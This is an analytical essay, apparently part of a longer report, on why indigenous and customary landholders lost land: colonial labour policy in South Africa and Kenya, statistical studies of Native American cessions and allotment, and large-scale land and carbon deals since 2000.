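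The Natives Land Act took effect in June 1913. It listed reserves covering about 7 percent of South Africa for roughly two-thirds of its people, and barred Africans from buying or leasing land from whites elsewhere without the governor-general's permission. In the Orange Free State it also ended sharecropping. The writer Sol Plaatje travelled through the province that winter and met evicted families on the roads with their starving cattle. The families received no compensation because they had not legally owned the land. In 1936 Parliament provided for the reserves to grow to about 13 percent of the country.

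Land and crops had gained value before the act, but the act was an odd way to collect land rent. White landowners were already receiving rent from African tenants, often more than they could have earned by farming the land themselves, and the act forbade them to make such contracts. It still let them house an African family whose men worked for them at least 90 days a year. Allowing tenants to provide labour but not money is hard to explain unless the law's supporters wanted workers.

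### Land taken to obtain labour

By 1829 the English writer Edward Gibbon Wakefield had argued that colonies with plenty of land had few labourers because a labourer who could buy a farm cheaply soon stopped working for wages. His favourite example was Thomas Peel, who took capital and several hundred people to Western Australia and, the story went, was soon left without a servant to make his bed. Wakefield proposed that governments charge a "sufficient price" for empty land, high enough to keep newcomers working for some years, and spend the proceeds on bringing out more labourers. A man who saves £10 a year can buy an 80-acre farm after two years if land is 5 shillings an acre, but only after eight years if it is £1 an acre.

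Marx devoted the last chapter of the first volume of *Capital* to Wakefield, who he thought had accidentally revealed that capitalists need workers without land. Wakefield's scheme was for European emigrants, and it made land expensive without evicting anyone. Governments in southern and eastern Africa applied similar reasoning to people who already had land.

Officials and settlers in the Cape and Kenya were open about limiting Africans' land to make them work for wages. Cecil Rhodes, as prime minister of the Cape, introduced the Glen Grey Act of 1894, which gave African families in one district individual plots of about eight acres, one to a man. Younger sons would have to find work elsewhere, and those who did not faced a tax of 10 shillings a year. The plots could not be sold without the government's consent, so individual title here was hardly a way to transfer land to whites. The tax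 raised little, and the Cape repealed it in 1905. In Kenya, Delamere told a labour commission in 1912–13 that settlers would never have enough workers while every African had enough land to live on. Settlers asked the commission for smaller reserves and higher taxes. A later ordinance required Africans living on settlers' farms to work for the owner for 180 days a year.

Someone who wants income from the land itself can be expected to take the best of it, leave the worst and accept any tenant who pays. Someone who wants workers may also seize land he has no use for, keep the occupants on it and object to Africans renting or buying land anywhere. Much of the settlers' land in Kenya lay uncultivated for decades, and tens of thousands of Kikuyu families lived on it as labourers. This evidence and the South African rule on tenants make the labour motive convincing in both colonies.

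Demand for local labour does not explain the other two cases. Miners in the Black Hills wanted the Sioux gone, and New Zealand's settlers mostly relied on family labour and immigrants. Even in Africa, employers disagreed. White farmers wanted families to leave the reserves and live on their farms, while mine owners preferred the families to stay in the reserves and feed themselves, which let the mines pay migrant men less than a family needed to live on. The historical sociologist Harold Wolpe made this argument in 1972, and it helps explain why the South African government kept the reserves when it could have abolished them.

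Settlers' need for labour is only partly a rival explanation to rising land value, because the railway and the gold mines made land more profitable and workers scarcer at the same time. A highland farm was worth little to a settler without workers to pick his coffee. In Baker and Conning's model, enclosers gain from a fall in wages that nobody planned, whereas Delamere was asking for one. The 1913 act also resembles *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, since both stopped settlers from competing in ways that would have benefited the people they were dealing with. A single white landowner gained by offering a good African farmer better terms than neighbouring landowners did, just as a single speculator gained by outbidding his rivals.

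### Strategy, ideology and votes

Strategic motives affected the timing of several of these losses. Britain restricted purchases west of the Appalachians in 1763 partly to avoid wars, and it built the Uganda Railway to hold territory. Strategy could protect indigenous holders or expose them to loss, depending on whether the government needed their goodwill. Marshall remarked that Native nations were "too powerful and brave not to be dreaded", so the British had to calm their fears for their property. The United States had less reason to do so once those nations had lost much of their power.

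The belief that hunters and herders did not really own their land changed more slowly. It was old by 1823 and still current in 1915, so it cannot explain why the Sioux lost the Black Hills in 1877 rather than in 1868. It does help explain why hunters and herders were the weak holders. Fletcher treats the ruling that Indian title was inferior as the first step in dispossession.

Settlers could also vote, or at least lobby, while most of the people whose land they wanted could not. Kades points out that legislatures from New Hampshire to Georgia adopted the ban on private purchases because it suited their voters, and Native sellers had no say. New Zealand's settlers had their own parliament from 1854, but Māori got four seats only in 1867, after the Native Land Court had started work.

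South Africa allows a rare comparison under a single law. In the Cape, unlike the other three provinces, African men could vote on the same terms as whites if they had enough property or income, and owning land helped them qualify. In 1917 the country's highest court ruled that the Natives Land Act could not apply in the Cape, because keeping Africans from acquiring land would interfere with their right to vote. The Cape differed from the other provinces in other ways, but this protection followed directly from the franchise. Africans there remained free to buy land until 1936, when Parliament removed them from the common voters' roll and extended the land restrictions to the Cape.

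## Statistical studies of land loss in North America

The Black Hills are famous because the Sioux lost them, so their case alone cannot show whether land generally changed hands sooner where demand for it was rising. To test this, economists and historians have compared hundreds of cessions, the formal transfers of territory from Native nations to the United States. Most of these studies rely on maps and notes that Charles Royce compiled for the federal government in 1899.

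### What the government paid

In *Accounting for Conquest*, Lee (2017) added up what the United States spent on 222 cessions between 1804 and 1970. All lay within the Louisiana Purchase, the territory west of the Mississippi to which France sold its claim in 1803. The cessions averaged about 2.6 million acres and totaled 576 million. The total exceeds the territory's area because the government acquired some places twice, often after resettling another nation there. A few expensive cessions raised the average original payment to 31.3 cents an acre, while the median was 3.4 cents.

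Some early purchases east of the Mississippi were cheaper still. Around 1840, T. Hartley Crawford, the federal commissioner of Indian affairs, sent the Secretary of War a table of every purchase since the 1790s. In 1795 the government paid the Wyandots, Delawares and others $210,000 for 11.8 million acres, or 1.8 cents an acre. In 1803 it paid the Delawares, Shawnees and others $4,000 for about 2 million acres, or a fifth of a cent an acre. From 1820 it charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre.

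The price settlers paid overstates what the land was worth at the time of the treaty, since the government still had to survey it and wait for buyers. Later court cases give a better measure. From 1946 to 1978 a federal tribunal, the Indian Claims Commission, estimated the market value of land when a nation lost it and subtracted what the government had paid. The Ponca had ceded more than 2 million acres in 1858. The commission found that the government had spent $455,500 on the purchase, and it awarded the Ponca another $1,878,500, so the original payment was about a fifth of the land's value.

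Lee notes that 58 percent of the 550 claims the commission completed led to an award. These awards are good evidence that many nations received less than their land was worth, even by the government's valuation. They may not represent all cessions, because a nation had to bring a claim and prove that it alone had occupied the land. The awards also understate the loss, because they came about a century late and the commission rarely added interest.

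### Settlers in the next county

Low prices do not show that rising demand led to the transfers. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2021), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*, tested whether nations lost land sooner when settlers lived nearby. For each modern county, they recorded the first year in which a nation ceded any of the land. They also recorded the number of settlers per square mile at the start of each decade, both in the county and in its most densely settled neighbour. They then estimated a hazard model, which relates the chance of an event in each period to the conditions at the time:

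h(t) = h<sub>0</sub>(t)e<sup>xβ</sup>.

Here h(t) is the rate at which counties not yet ceded are ceded in decade t, x measures settlement, β is the size of its effect, and h<sub>0</sub>(t) is the rate without that effect. If β were 0.7 for a lightly settled neighbour, for example, having one would roughly double the rate, because e<sup>0.7</sup> is about 2.

Carlos and colleagues studied land cessions from 1790 to 1871, when the treaty period ended. They found that land in a county changed hands faster if adjacent counties were more settled. Even light settlement in adjacent counties made a cession more likely, after they allowed for settlers already living in the county.

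This result is less certain than the number of counties suggests, for two reasons. An average cession covered several modern counties, so neighbouring counties often changed hands under the same treaty and are not independent cases. Settlers also moved to places where they expected the government to open land soon, so some of this settlement may have been a result of the coming cession rather than a cause of it.

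### Land value or settler power?

An adjacent settlement could speed up a cession in three ways. It made the land more valuable to other settlers, who would have a market and neighbours close by (raising r<sub>e</sub> in the models' notation). It left less game, which made the land less valuable to the people already there (lowering r<sub>c</sub>). It also brought voters, militiamen and squatters to the boundary (lowering τ). A count of settlers per square mile cannot separate these effects.

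The political scientist Arthur Spirling analysed the wording of treaties and later land agreements with Native nations from 1784 to 1911 and found that it became harsher over the century. If the nations had held secure rights, more demand for their land should have brought them better offers. Carlos and her co-authors conclude that the nations were losing bargaining power even as settlers' demand for their land grew. This reading is reasonable, although it combines a comparison between counties with a trend over a century in which much else changed. A closer test would be whether an individual treaty was harsher when more settlers lived next to the land it covered.

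In *The elasticity of force*, a master's thesis supervised by Terry Anderson, Wood (1992) developed a theory of how the threat of force affects a negotiated price and tested it on treaties with Native nations. Wood concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land.

The reasoning follows Anderson's model of raid and trade. Suppose an acre is worth $1 to settlers, who could seize it at a cost of 30 cents. They will pay no more than 30 cents for it. If a railway then raises its value to $2 and an army post cuts the cost of seizure to 10 cents, they will pay no more than 10 cents, so the holders receive less although the land is worth twice as much. The railway alone would have left the limit at 30 cents, so the holders still would not have received a better price.

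California after the gold rush shows how hard it was to protect valuable land with a treaty. In 1851 more than 100 nations signed 18 treaties that ceded about 66.5 million acres and reserved about 8.5 million for themselves. The Senate rejected the treaties, and the nations lost the land without compensation. One of California's senators explained that some of the reservations contained minerals, and that once mining there became profitable, miners would move in and the army would be unable to remove them.

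Michigan was under the same federal government as Georgia, but demand for its land was lower. By 1838 officials were pressing Native communities in Michigan to move west, but most refused, and only 651 of roughly 8,000 people left. In the same decade the army marched the Cherokee out of Georgia, where their farmland was productive and prospectors had found gold. Carlos and her co-authors think Michigan's poorer land and harsher climate probably explain the difference. The comparison suggests that land value mattered, since the same army could have enforced removal in both places, but Georgia's state government was also unusually determined to expel the Cherokee.

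Settlement could also help the government keep land it had already taken. In *Late Homesteading*, Allen and Leonard (2024) ask why the United States gave away so much farmland after 1895, when it no longer needed settlers to hold territory against armed rivals. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, a family could acquire a farm by living on and improving it, usually for five years. Of nearly 1.3 million homesteads in 16 western states, 63 percent date from after 1895.

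Allen and Leonard used Royce's notes to sort the cessions into two groups. They counted land as "ceded" if a nation had apparently agreed to give it up and received something in return, and as "taken" if the government had acted alone, paid nothing, ignored an unratified treaty or overridden open opposition. After 1895, plots on taken land were about 11 percent more likely to go to homesteaders, and less likely to go to cash buyers, than similar plots on ceded land.

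Allen and Leonard suggest that the risk of a court challenge lowered the value of taken land, often to less than the $1.25 an acre that cash buyers had to pay. Homesteaders, who gave labour instead of cash, were still willing to claim it. Once families had built houses there, a nation that won its case could expect money but was unlikely to get the land back. The statistics fit this explanation, though they cannot establish what officials intended. If the explanation is right, settlement was partly a tool of federal power, and studies should not treat it simply as a measure of demand.

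### How much land remained

In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, Farrell, Burow and colleagues measured the total loss of tribal land by comparing each tribe's earliest recorded territory in what is now the contiguous United States with its present land. The figures here come from the corrected version of December 2021.

Tribes once had a documented presence on about 7 million square kilometres (1.7 billion acres). Their recognised lands now cover about 427,000 square kilometres (105 million acres), a fall of 93.9 percent. The fall is 98.9 percent if land that several tribes used is counted once for each tribe. Of the tribes in the historical records, 42.1 percent have no federally or state-recognised land today. The others hold an average of 2.6 percent of their former area, and half of them hold less than about 0.4 percent. Their present lands lie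 an average of 239 kilometres from their historical ones.

Near-total loss is beyond dispute, but the percentages are inexact. Farrell and colleagues counted a whole modern county as a tribe's territory if the tribe had lived in any part of it, but measured present lands along precise boundaries. This exaggerates the loss for a tribe that used only a corner of a county. Gaps in the records understate the loss, because undocumented tribes are left out. The present-day total also includes large statistical areas in Oklahoma, where private owners have long held much of the land.

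### Oil, farmland and climate

If the people who took tribal land wanted the most valuable parts, tribes should have been left with the least valuable. Farrell and his co-authors compared the land tribes once held with the land they hold now.

| Feature | Present lands compared with historical lands |
|---|---|
| Oil and gas basins | 19 percent less likely to lie over one |
| Elevation | 21 percent lower |
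| Ruggedness | 29 percent less rugged |
| Soil carbon | No clear difference |
| Annual precipitation | 23 percent lower |
| Days above 100°F (38°C) | Almost two more a year |
| Wildfire hazard | No clear average difference, though higher for 47.7 percent of tribes |

The results for farming are mixed. Low, level ground is easier to plough and to reach by road, but it is worth less to a farmer if it gets too little rain. The change in terrain may also reflect the loss of mountain land that tribes had used for hunting and other purposes. The federal government now manages much of that land.

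Most of the losses happened too early for the government to have taken the land for its oil. The records of oil and gas wells in the study begin in 1859. By Lee's figures, Native nations had ceded more than half of the area in his study when the Civil War began in 1861, and nearly 77 percent by 1871. Few people then knew which land lay over oil, and the market for oil was small. The government even moved many eastern and midwestern tribes to what became Oklahoma, which turned out to have a great deal of oil. When Farrell and his co-authors leave out Oklahoma's tribal areas, the shortfall in oil and gas basins grows from 19 to 24 percent.

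Tribes may therefore have less oil today only because settlers wanted the land above it for farms, routes and towns. Still, the finding shows that the earlier losses cost tribes some later oil income. To show that oil itself led to dispossession, a study would have to follow land that tribes still held when prospectors found oil there, and compare it with similar land where they found none.

The same problem of timing applies to climate, since nobody in 1850 chose land for its exposure to heat in 2020. Rainfall is more informative because farmers at the time could see which land was dry. The lower rainfall on present tribal lands fits the idea that settlers took the better-watered areas. But settlement also spread from the wetter east to the drier west, so tribes could have ended up on dry land because settlers reached it last, even if nobody compared rainfall.

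### Allotment under the Dawes Act

Allotment gives a better test because officials could inspect the farmland on the reservations where it applied. The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, let the government divide a reservation into individual plots without the tribe's consent. Some supporters thought private farms would help Native families assimilate, while others wanted to open the land to white settlers.

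A federal agent typically assigned each family 160 acres and declared the rest of the reservation "surplus", which settlers could buy or claim. On a reservation of 1 million acres with 1,000 families, the plots would take up 160,000 acres and leave 840,000 for outsiders. The tribe was supposed to receive the proceeds of surplus sales, but it could not refuse to sell.

The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, or until an agent declared the owner "competent", and during that time the owner could not freely sell it. Once he had full title, he could sell or mortgage the plot, but he also had to pay property tax, and the local government could sell the land if he fell behind. A family that grew its own food and earned little cash might lose its farm over a small tax debt. Allen and Leonard report that the Burke Act of 1906 and federal "competency commissions" in the following decade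 converted a great deal of land to full title, and that much of it then passed to white buyers.

By the time Congress ended allotment in 1934, 90 to 100 million acres had left the reservations, about two-thirds of the land tribes had held in 1887. According to Leonard, Parker and Anderson (2017), tribes still held about 29.5 million acres in common in 1933, and the government held another 17.8 million in trust for individuals. Only 22.3 million acres within the reservations were under full individual title, and Native owners still had some of that. Most of the loss therefore probably came from surplus land, which no Native family had the chance to own or sell individually.

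### Did better land go first?

Leonard, Parker and Anderson (2020), in *Land quality, land rights, and indigenous poverty*, find that the government did more to create individual titles and bring in settlers where reservation land was good. In the 2017 draft, they counted land as prime if its soil scored at least 13 on a scale from 0 to 20 and it received at least 15 inches of rain between March and August. The soil score depends on the ground's physical structure, so later farming should not have changed it much. Reservations with the poorest land were generally not allotted. Those with middling land ended up with a mix of individual trust plots, full private titles and tribal land, and on the best land private titles replaced nearly everything else.

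Leonard and colleagues cite the economic historian Leonard Carlson, who found that the government allotted reservations earlier in states with more rainfall and faster population growth. This fits the dispossession claim better than the oil evidence does, because settlers could recognise good farmland and knew where demand was growing. But states with fast-growing populations also had more voters asking Congress to open reservations, so Carlson's result is ambiguous in the same way as the study of neighbouring counties.

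Allen and Leonard see the earlier seizures differently, citing research that attributes them mainly to military strength and politics and little to farm quality. Both findings could be right, since the government may have taken whole regions when it became strong enough and then chosen among the remaining reservations by soil quality.

### Does individual title protect a weak holder?

Allotment gave Native families surveyed plots and deeds, but the land that stayed in Native hands was mostly land that its holders could not sell. The restriction on sale seems to have protected them better than the deed did, although Demsetz's theory suggests that a family with a surveyed plot and a deed would be more secure than one relying on custom.

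The comparison is imperfect. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* explains that every plot began in trust and that local officials later chose which to convert to full title. They may have chosen better land, or owners they thought more likely to manage on their own. Unallotted reservations often had land that few settlers wanted, so they might have kept it under any form of title.

Acreage figures, like the English land tax returns, do not separate owners who sold at a fair price from those who lost their farms over unpaid tax. *Land Titles and Dispossession* compares households on two Minnesota reservations, only one of which the government allotted. On the allotted reservation, home ownership fell sharply, households became larger, and many people stopped farming for themselves and took wage work. If most families had sold on good terms, more of them should have kept a home. Two reservations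 are a small sample, but the result suggests that many allottees ended up worse off.

The restriction on sale also created problems for owners. They could not use trust land as security for a loan, lease it without federal approval, or leave it to a single heir. If every owner of a 160-acre plot has four heirs, the plot has 64 owners after three generations, each with a share equal to 2.5 acres. Any of them who wants to farm it has to get the others to agree.

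The protection that kept land in Native hands also made it harder to earn a living from that land. Between 1970 and 2010, Native incomes were lower on reservations with a middling share of prime land than on those with a low or high share. Leonard and colleagues think this is because reservations with middling land had the most divided ownership. Once the calculation allows for divided ownership, better land goes with higher incomes, as it does in the rest of the country.

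In Canada, the British Crown made treaties for Indigenous land in some regions, while settlers occupied others without any treaty. Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2023), in *Institutional Drift, Property Rights, and Economic Development*, find that communities with historical treaties have substantially lower incomes today than those without. They attribute this to Canada's later recognition of Aboriginal title, which greatly strengthened the bargaining position of communities that had never signed away their land in a treaty. Incomes are only an indirect measure of control over land, and the two groups of regions differ in other ways. But the legal change provides a measure of bargaining power that does not depend on what anyone was paid, and most studies of the United States lack such a measure.

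## Land deals since 2000 in databases and country comparisons

Studies of North America had to infer demand for land from where settlers lived, but settlers chose where to live partly based on where they expected the government to open land next. The rise in world food prices in 2007 and 2008 is easier to interpret because it made farmland more valuable in many countries at once, and the villagers on that land had not caused it.

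Government investment funds, private equity funds and food companies began looking for farmland abroad. Some no longer trusted the international food market to supply them, and others were speculating on future demand, according to the IMF's magazine, Finance & Development (2012). Fuel had also become expensive, and Wolford (2023) notes that investors wanted land for biofuels as well as food. Between 1961 and 2007, the world's farmland had grown by about 4.1 million hectares a year, 1.8 million of them in Africa (a hectare is about 2.5 acres). In 2009 alone, investors concluded or were negotiating deals for at least 56.6 million hectares. Of these, 39.7 million were in Africa, equal to about 22 years of growth at Africa's earlier rate. Madagascar's government fell that year, after news reports that it planned to give a South Korean company 1.3 million hectares for nothing.

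Food prices soon dropped, but reports of new deals kept coming. Investors may have expected prices to rise again. By then journalists were also looking for such stories, so the number of reports may not reflect the number of deals.

### Who signs and who is paid

Suppose a company wants 10,000 hectares for sugar cane in a district where nobody has a registered title. Families farm some of the land by custom, leave some fallow and graze animals on the rest. The state claims the land, or at least the power to decide who may lease it. The company usually starts with the government's investment agency, which may keep a "land bank", a list of land on offer. Officials or the company then approach the chief or village council and hold a meeting. In many countries the government then converts the land from customary to state land before granting a lease.

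German, Schoneveld and Mwangi (2011), in *Contemporary processes of large-scale land acquisition by investors*, compared the law with practice in four African countries. The law gives villagers a very different role in each country.

| Country | Who must agree | Who must be consulted | Who receives payment by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | The traditional council (the paramount chief and elders) | The owner or occupier | The council, the chief's office and the district assembly share the rent |
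| Mozambique | The state, after the district administrator checks for existing rights | The local community | The state receives a tax and annual rent |
| Tanzania | The village council and assembly, then the land minister and the president | The village assembly, which can question the investor | People who lose land, for improvements, lost profits and moving costs |
| Zambia | The chief and district council, then the commissioner of lands and the president | "Members of the community" | The state, though environmental rules also call for payments to people affected |

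In Ghana, a family is entitled to land of equal value if the state takes its plot, but if the traditional council leases the same plot to a company, the law requires only "provisions" for displaced people. In Zambia, the chief and the district council certify that they have consulted the community, so people who favour a deal can also vouch for everyone else's consent. Tanzania gives villagers the most say, but their land must become "general land" under the central government before a deal can go ahead, and the government's policy was to raise the share of general land to about 20 percent by converting village land.

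German and her co-authors found strikingly similar results for villagers in all four countries they studied, even though Tanzanian law gave villagers noticeably stronger protection than Zambian law. Each country recognised customary rights, but those rights seldom got adequate protection once negotiations began. Foreign companies pushed for deals, but governments and customary leaders also often offered the land themselves, partly because they believed that foreign investment would bring development and partly because they could collect money from the transfer. When chiefs or officials keep that money, it is an example of what economists call elite capture, in which leaders or well-connected citizens divert their community's land or income to themselves.

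The comparison covers 25 investments, 19 of them in biofuels and only two in Tanzania, which is too few to show that the law makes no difference. But the comparison does suggest that a right to be consulted gives holders little protection when the officials who run the consultation are also recruiting investors. German and her co-authors cite a United Nations estimate that 87 percent of Africa's investment agencies were promoting foreign investment in farming. A company may therefore pay a substantial sum, a high τ in the models' terms, while the holders receive almost nothing.

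### Counting the deals

Research institutes and development organisations set up the Land Matrix in 2009 to find out how much land was really changing hands. Its regional teams in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe collect reports of deals, and anyone can submit a deal or a correction through its website. The Land Matrix counts sales, leases and concessions of at least 200 hectares since 2000 in low- and middle-income countries. As Kubitza, Grislain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large-scale land acquisitions for carbon offsetting*, a deal appears in the public database only if the team has an investor's name, a source and a figure for the deal's size. They treat a deal as concluded when credible sources confirm a signed contract or an oral agreement.

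The database distinguishes between the area an investor wants, the area in the contract and the area in use. A company might announce 100,000 hectares, sign for 40,000 and plant 5,000. The press could report all three figures as the size of the same "land grab".

In 2020 the Land Matrix database held 1,865 international farming deals, according to Land Matrix's *More than 10 years after the surge of large-scale land acquisitions*. Investors had sought 33 million hectares and concluded deals for 30 million. Between 9 and 22 million of those hectares were not yet in production. Kubitza and colleagues still put the farming total at around 30 million hectares in 2025. Either few new deals have been concluded since 2020, or the teams have been slow to find them. *The spectacular global land rush* argues that the rush is over but that land grabbing continues with less media attention.

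The campaign organisation FIAN (2025) gives a much higher figure of about 65 million hectares in international deals since 2000.

| What the figure counts | Period | Million hectares |
|---|---|---|
| Deals concluded or under negotiation (Finance & Development) | 2009 | 56.6 |
| Land sought in international farming deals (Land Matrix) | 2000–2020 | 33 |
| Land in concluded farming deals (Land Matrix) | 2000–2020 | 30 |
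| Land in production under those deals (Land Matrix) | 2020 | 8 to 21 |
| Farming deals (Kubitza and colleagues) | 2000–2025 | about 30 |
| International deals (FIAN) | 2000–2025 | about 65 |

The press figure for 2009 is nearly twice the Land Matrix's confirmed total for two decades, so many of the announced deals probably came to nothing. *What Drives the Global Land Rush* (Arezki, Deininger and Selod, 2011) examined 464 projects that the press had reported between October 2008 and August 2009. Only 21 percent had started production, and about 30 percent were still at an exploratory stage. But villagers may still lose their land when a project fails, if the land passed to the state before it passed to the investor.

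Press reports also miss small deals. The median project size was 40,000 hectares in the reports that gave one. Official inventories, which the World Bank gathered in six countries for 2004–2009, show a median of 700 hectares in Ethiopia and 2,225 in Mozambique. Official figures need care too, because they can include older deals. Most of Liberia's 1.6 million hectares came from renegotiating existing agreements. The campaign group GRAIN, which collects press reports of land deals, said the Land Matrix's data were improving but noted that a 60,000-hectare deal in Kazakhstan was missing.

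The largest omission is probably deals by domestic investors. In farming and forestry, the Land Matrix tries to list every international deal but not every domestic one, according to the guide to its data, *LM Database Introduction / Read First*. Since 2024 it has also aimed to list all deals for wind farms, solar parks and carbon projects, but that part is still incomplete. In the World Bank's inventories, domestic investors had 97 percent of the area in Nigeria, 78 percent in Sudan and 7 percent in Liberia. Across the six countries they had about 59 percent, or 6.6 million of 11.2 million hectares. Villagers who lose land to a general or a businessman from the capital are less likely to appear in an international count than those who lose it to a foreign fund.

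### Where investors went

A list of deals cannot show what attracted investors unless it is compared with places they avoided. Arezki and his co-authors made this comparison with a gravity model, which economists normally use to study trade. Such a model uses the size of two countries, the distance between them and other characteristics to predict how much business they do with each other. Their model predicts the number of farmland projects that investors from one country planned or started in another. It covers more than 20,000 pairs of countries, most of which had no projects.

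The expected number of projects is

N = e<sup>β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …</sup>,

where each x is a characteristic of the pair and each β measures its effect. A positive β means that more of the characteristic goes with more projects. The coefficients below come from the working paper of November 2011 and from slightly different versions of the model.

| Characteristic | β | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable unforested land in the host country | 0.466 | 10 percent more land goes with almost 5 percent more projects |
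| Security of local land rights | −0.208 | One point more on the index goes with about 19 percent fewer projects |
| Weak legal protection for investors | −0.001 | No clear relationship |
| Control of corruption | −0.007 | Slightly fewer projects where control is better, but the evidence is weak |
| Former colonial tie | 1.170 | About three times as many projects |

The index of land rights combines how secure existing holders are, whether the law recognizes their claims, whether the country has a land policy, and how much conflict there is over land. In a simpler model that counts all projects in each host country, a drop in the index as large as the gap between Brazil and Angola is associated with 33 percent more projects. The published article, *What Drives the Global “Land Rush”?* (2015), also finds that insecure tenure is associated with more investor interest and that the general business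 climate has no significant effect.

Economists would normally expect investors to avoid countries where the government ignores property rights, because a plantation takes years to pay for itself and cannot be moved. In Finance & Development, the same three economists suggested that weak local rights let an investor get land quickly and cheaply, and that a powerful company can then defend the land with its own resources. If so, investors' greater power let them feel secure on land where the previous holders had not been.

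Cheap land is therefore part of the explanation, but land can also be cheap because it is poor or sparsely populated. The model partly accounts for this by controlling for the amount of suitable land or the value of the crops it could grow, and by counting land as available only if it is uncultivated, unprotected and has fewer than 25 people per square kilometre. The link with weak land rights remains among countries similar in these respects. But the model doesn't include land prices, and countries with plenty of land often have less formal tenure, so abundant land could still explain some of the effect.

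General misgovernment is a less convincing explanation, because the coefficient on land rights hardly changed when Arezki and his co-authors controlled for political stability. They did not control for income per head, however, so the land rights index may partly reflect poverty.

Reporting bias could work in either direction. Campaigners may look hardest for deals in countries known for land disputes, which would exaggerate the effect of weak rights. Deals may go unreported where the government controls the press, which would hide that effect. Arezki and his co-authors compared the reports with official records where they could. They traced most of the land that had changed hands to a press report, but could not find every reported project in the records.

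Another problem is that the index includes conflict over land, so deals that provoked protests could have lowered a country's score. The index and the press reports date from about the same time, so some of the weakness may have followed the investors' arrival. An index from before 2007 would give a better test.

The result is also less certain for projects that had reached production. Weak land rights were still associated with more of these projects in the model of country pairs, but not reliably in the model of host countries. Arezki and his co-authors suggest that insecure rights may attract investors and then hinder them, because villagers who never agreed to a deal resist it.

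These findings support the fourth part of the dispossession claim better than the second. They suggest that investors preferred places where holders had less power, but the model compares countries during a single boom, so it cannot show how many more deals the boom produced. It also counts projects rather than losses of land, and does not test whether weak rights mattered more where land was more valuable.

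### Jobs, capital and idle land

Supporters of these deals argue that poor countries have land to spare and lack the money to farm it well. The World Bank estimated that 445 million hectares worldwide were suitable for crops but unused, 201 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The African countries that interested large investors were all getting less than a quarter of the yield their farmland could produce. A foreign company might bring better seed, machinery, roads and wages.

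The case for investment is strongest where the people giving up land could refuse, or where public land was sold openly. In Argentina, efficient companies have leased fields from farmers for more than the farmers could have earned by working them. Peru auctioned about 235,500 hectares of public land after checking the bidders' technical plans. The auctions brought in almost $50 million of investment over 15 years and helped create many jobs and make the country a major exporter of fruit and vegetables.

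Giving land away or underpricing it has had worse results. Arezki and his co-authors report that Sudan's government gave land away without regard for its traditional users, which led to conflict and exhausted soil. In Indonesia, by some estimates, companies received and cleared up to 12 million hectares for oil palm but did not plant it. A company that pays little for land has less need to farm it, because it can profit from the timber or from waiting for the land's price to rise. Even with good intentions and ample capital, the Commonwealth Development Corporation, a British public investor, succeeded in only about 20 percent of its new farming ventures.

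The estimate of unused land is also generous. At 25 people per square kilometre, there are 20 hectares for each family of five. Satellite maps may show most of that land as uncultivated, although the family grazes animals and gathers fuel there and will return to its fallow fields in a few years. English enclosers likewise treated used land as unused when they called the commons "waste", whether by mistake or because it suited them.

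The low yields are a better argument for investment than for transferring land. If African farms produce less than a quarter of what they could, much of the gain could come from helping the existing farmers, who would keep the land and the larger harvest. In its third global review, the Land Matrix found that investors seldom consulted communities properly, and that people who lost land without consent or payment often got few economic benefits. Household surveys can measure those benefits more directly than a database of contracts.

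### Carbon, energy and minerals

Forests that were worth little to outsiders can now generate income if they are left standing. Companies buy carbon credits to offset their emissions. Each credit represents carbon dioxide that a project has removed from the air or kept out of it. Many projects do this by preventing deforestation, so their income depends on controlling what people do in the forest.

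By July 2025, Kubitza and colleagues had recorded 183 concluded land deals for carbon projects, covering 8.8 million hectares. Brazil, the Republic of the Congo and the Democratic Republic of the Congo each had more than 1 million hectares. Deals for another 1.1 million hectares had failed, and investors were seeking a further 1.2 million, though both figures are probably incomplete. Unlike the farming total, these counts include deals by domestic investors.

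The timing roughly fits the claim that rising value leads to transfers. Investors acquired land for carbon projects unusually quickly between 2019 and 2022, when the market was active. Demand for credits recovered strongly in 2021, before doubts about their quality brought prices down. Many of the deals are in remote areas with few roads, where distance had previously given people some protection from outside investors. Remoteness now protects these communities less, because carbon credits, unlike crops, do not have to be transported to market.

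The loss may be hard to see because the forest is still there and the villagers may be too. They can lose the right to clear a field, hunt or gather wood, much as English cottagers lost grazing without being evicted. In Kenya's Mau forest, the government has been evicting the Ogiek, an Indigenous people. Justin Kendrick of the Forest Peoples Programme, quoted in the Land Matrix's *Africa's carbon deals and the hidden tenure challenge*, believes that interest from offset companies is prompting the government to assert its control. This is an advocate's judgment, and records showing that evictions increased after the companies arrived would make it more convincing.

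In some carbon projects, the community keeps its land and shares the income, or farmers plant trees on their own plots. The Land Matrix leaves out these projects because no land changes hands, so its figures cannot show how often holders keep their land when carbon makes it valuable. Holders who keep their land may still earn little from the carbon. GRAIN describes a contract under which the company iTERAKA pays villagers 2 or 3 euro cents a year for each living tree, as an advance on their share of future revenue. A farmer with 1,000 trees would get €20 to €30 a year. The company deducts its costs before sharing the revenue, and the villagers have no say over what those costs include.

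A new United Nations carbon market could add to the demand for land. Carbon Market Watch's *Losing ground UN carbon market will likely fail to protect marginalised communities* (2026) reports on nearly 2,000 planned projects that need a lot of land, including forests, wind farms, solar parks and dams. It puts 426 at high risk of overlapping land that communities hold by custom, and another 319 close to such land. These are risks rather than recorded losses, since a developer might still pay the holders or move the project.

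In their national climate plans, governments have pledged to use more than 1 billion hectares of land to remove carbon, according to UBC Centre for Climate Justice's *The 2025 Land Gap Report* (2025). That area is about two-thirds the size of the world's arable land. The carbon deals recorded so far cover less than 1 percent as much land. Governments may never carry out many of these pledges, and they can meet some by restoring forests without transferring them to anyone.

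Renewable energy overlaps with more customary land than any other industrial use, according to a 2026 assessment led by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Down To Earth's *Nearly 60 per cent of customary lands in 64 countries* reports that industrial and commercial projects put pressure on almost 60 percent of the customary land the assessment mapped. The FAO's *New global report highlights slow progress in expanding secure land tenure* (2026) notes that only 35 percent of the world's land has formally documented owners or users. 1.1 billion adults think they are likely to lose some or all of their land or housing rights within five years. Their fears may have causes other than investors, such as family disputes or rising rents.

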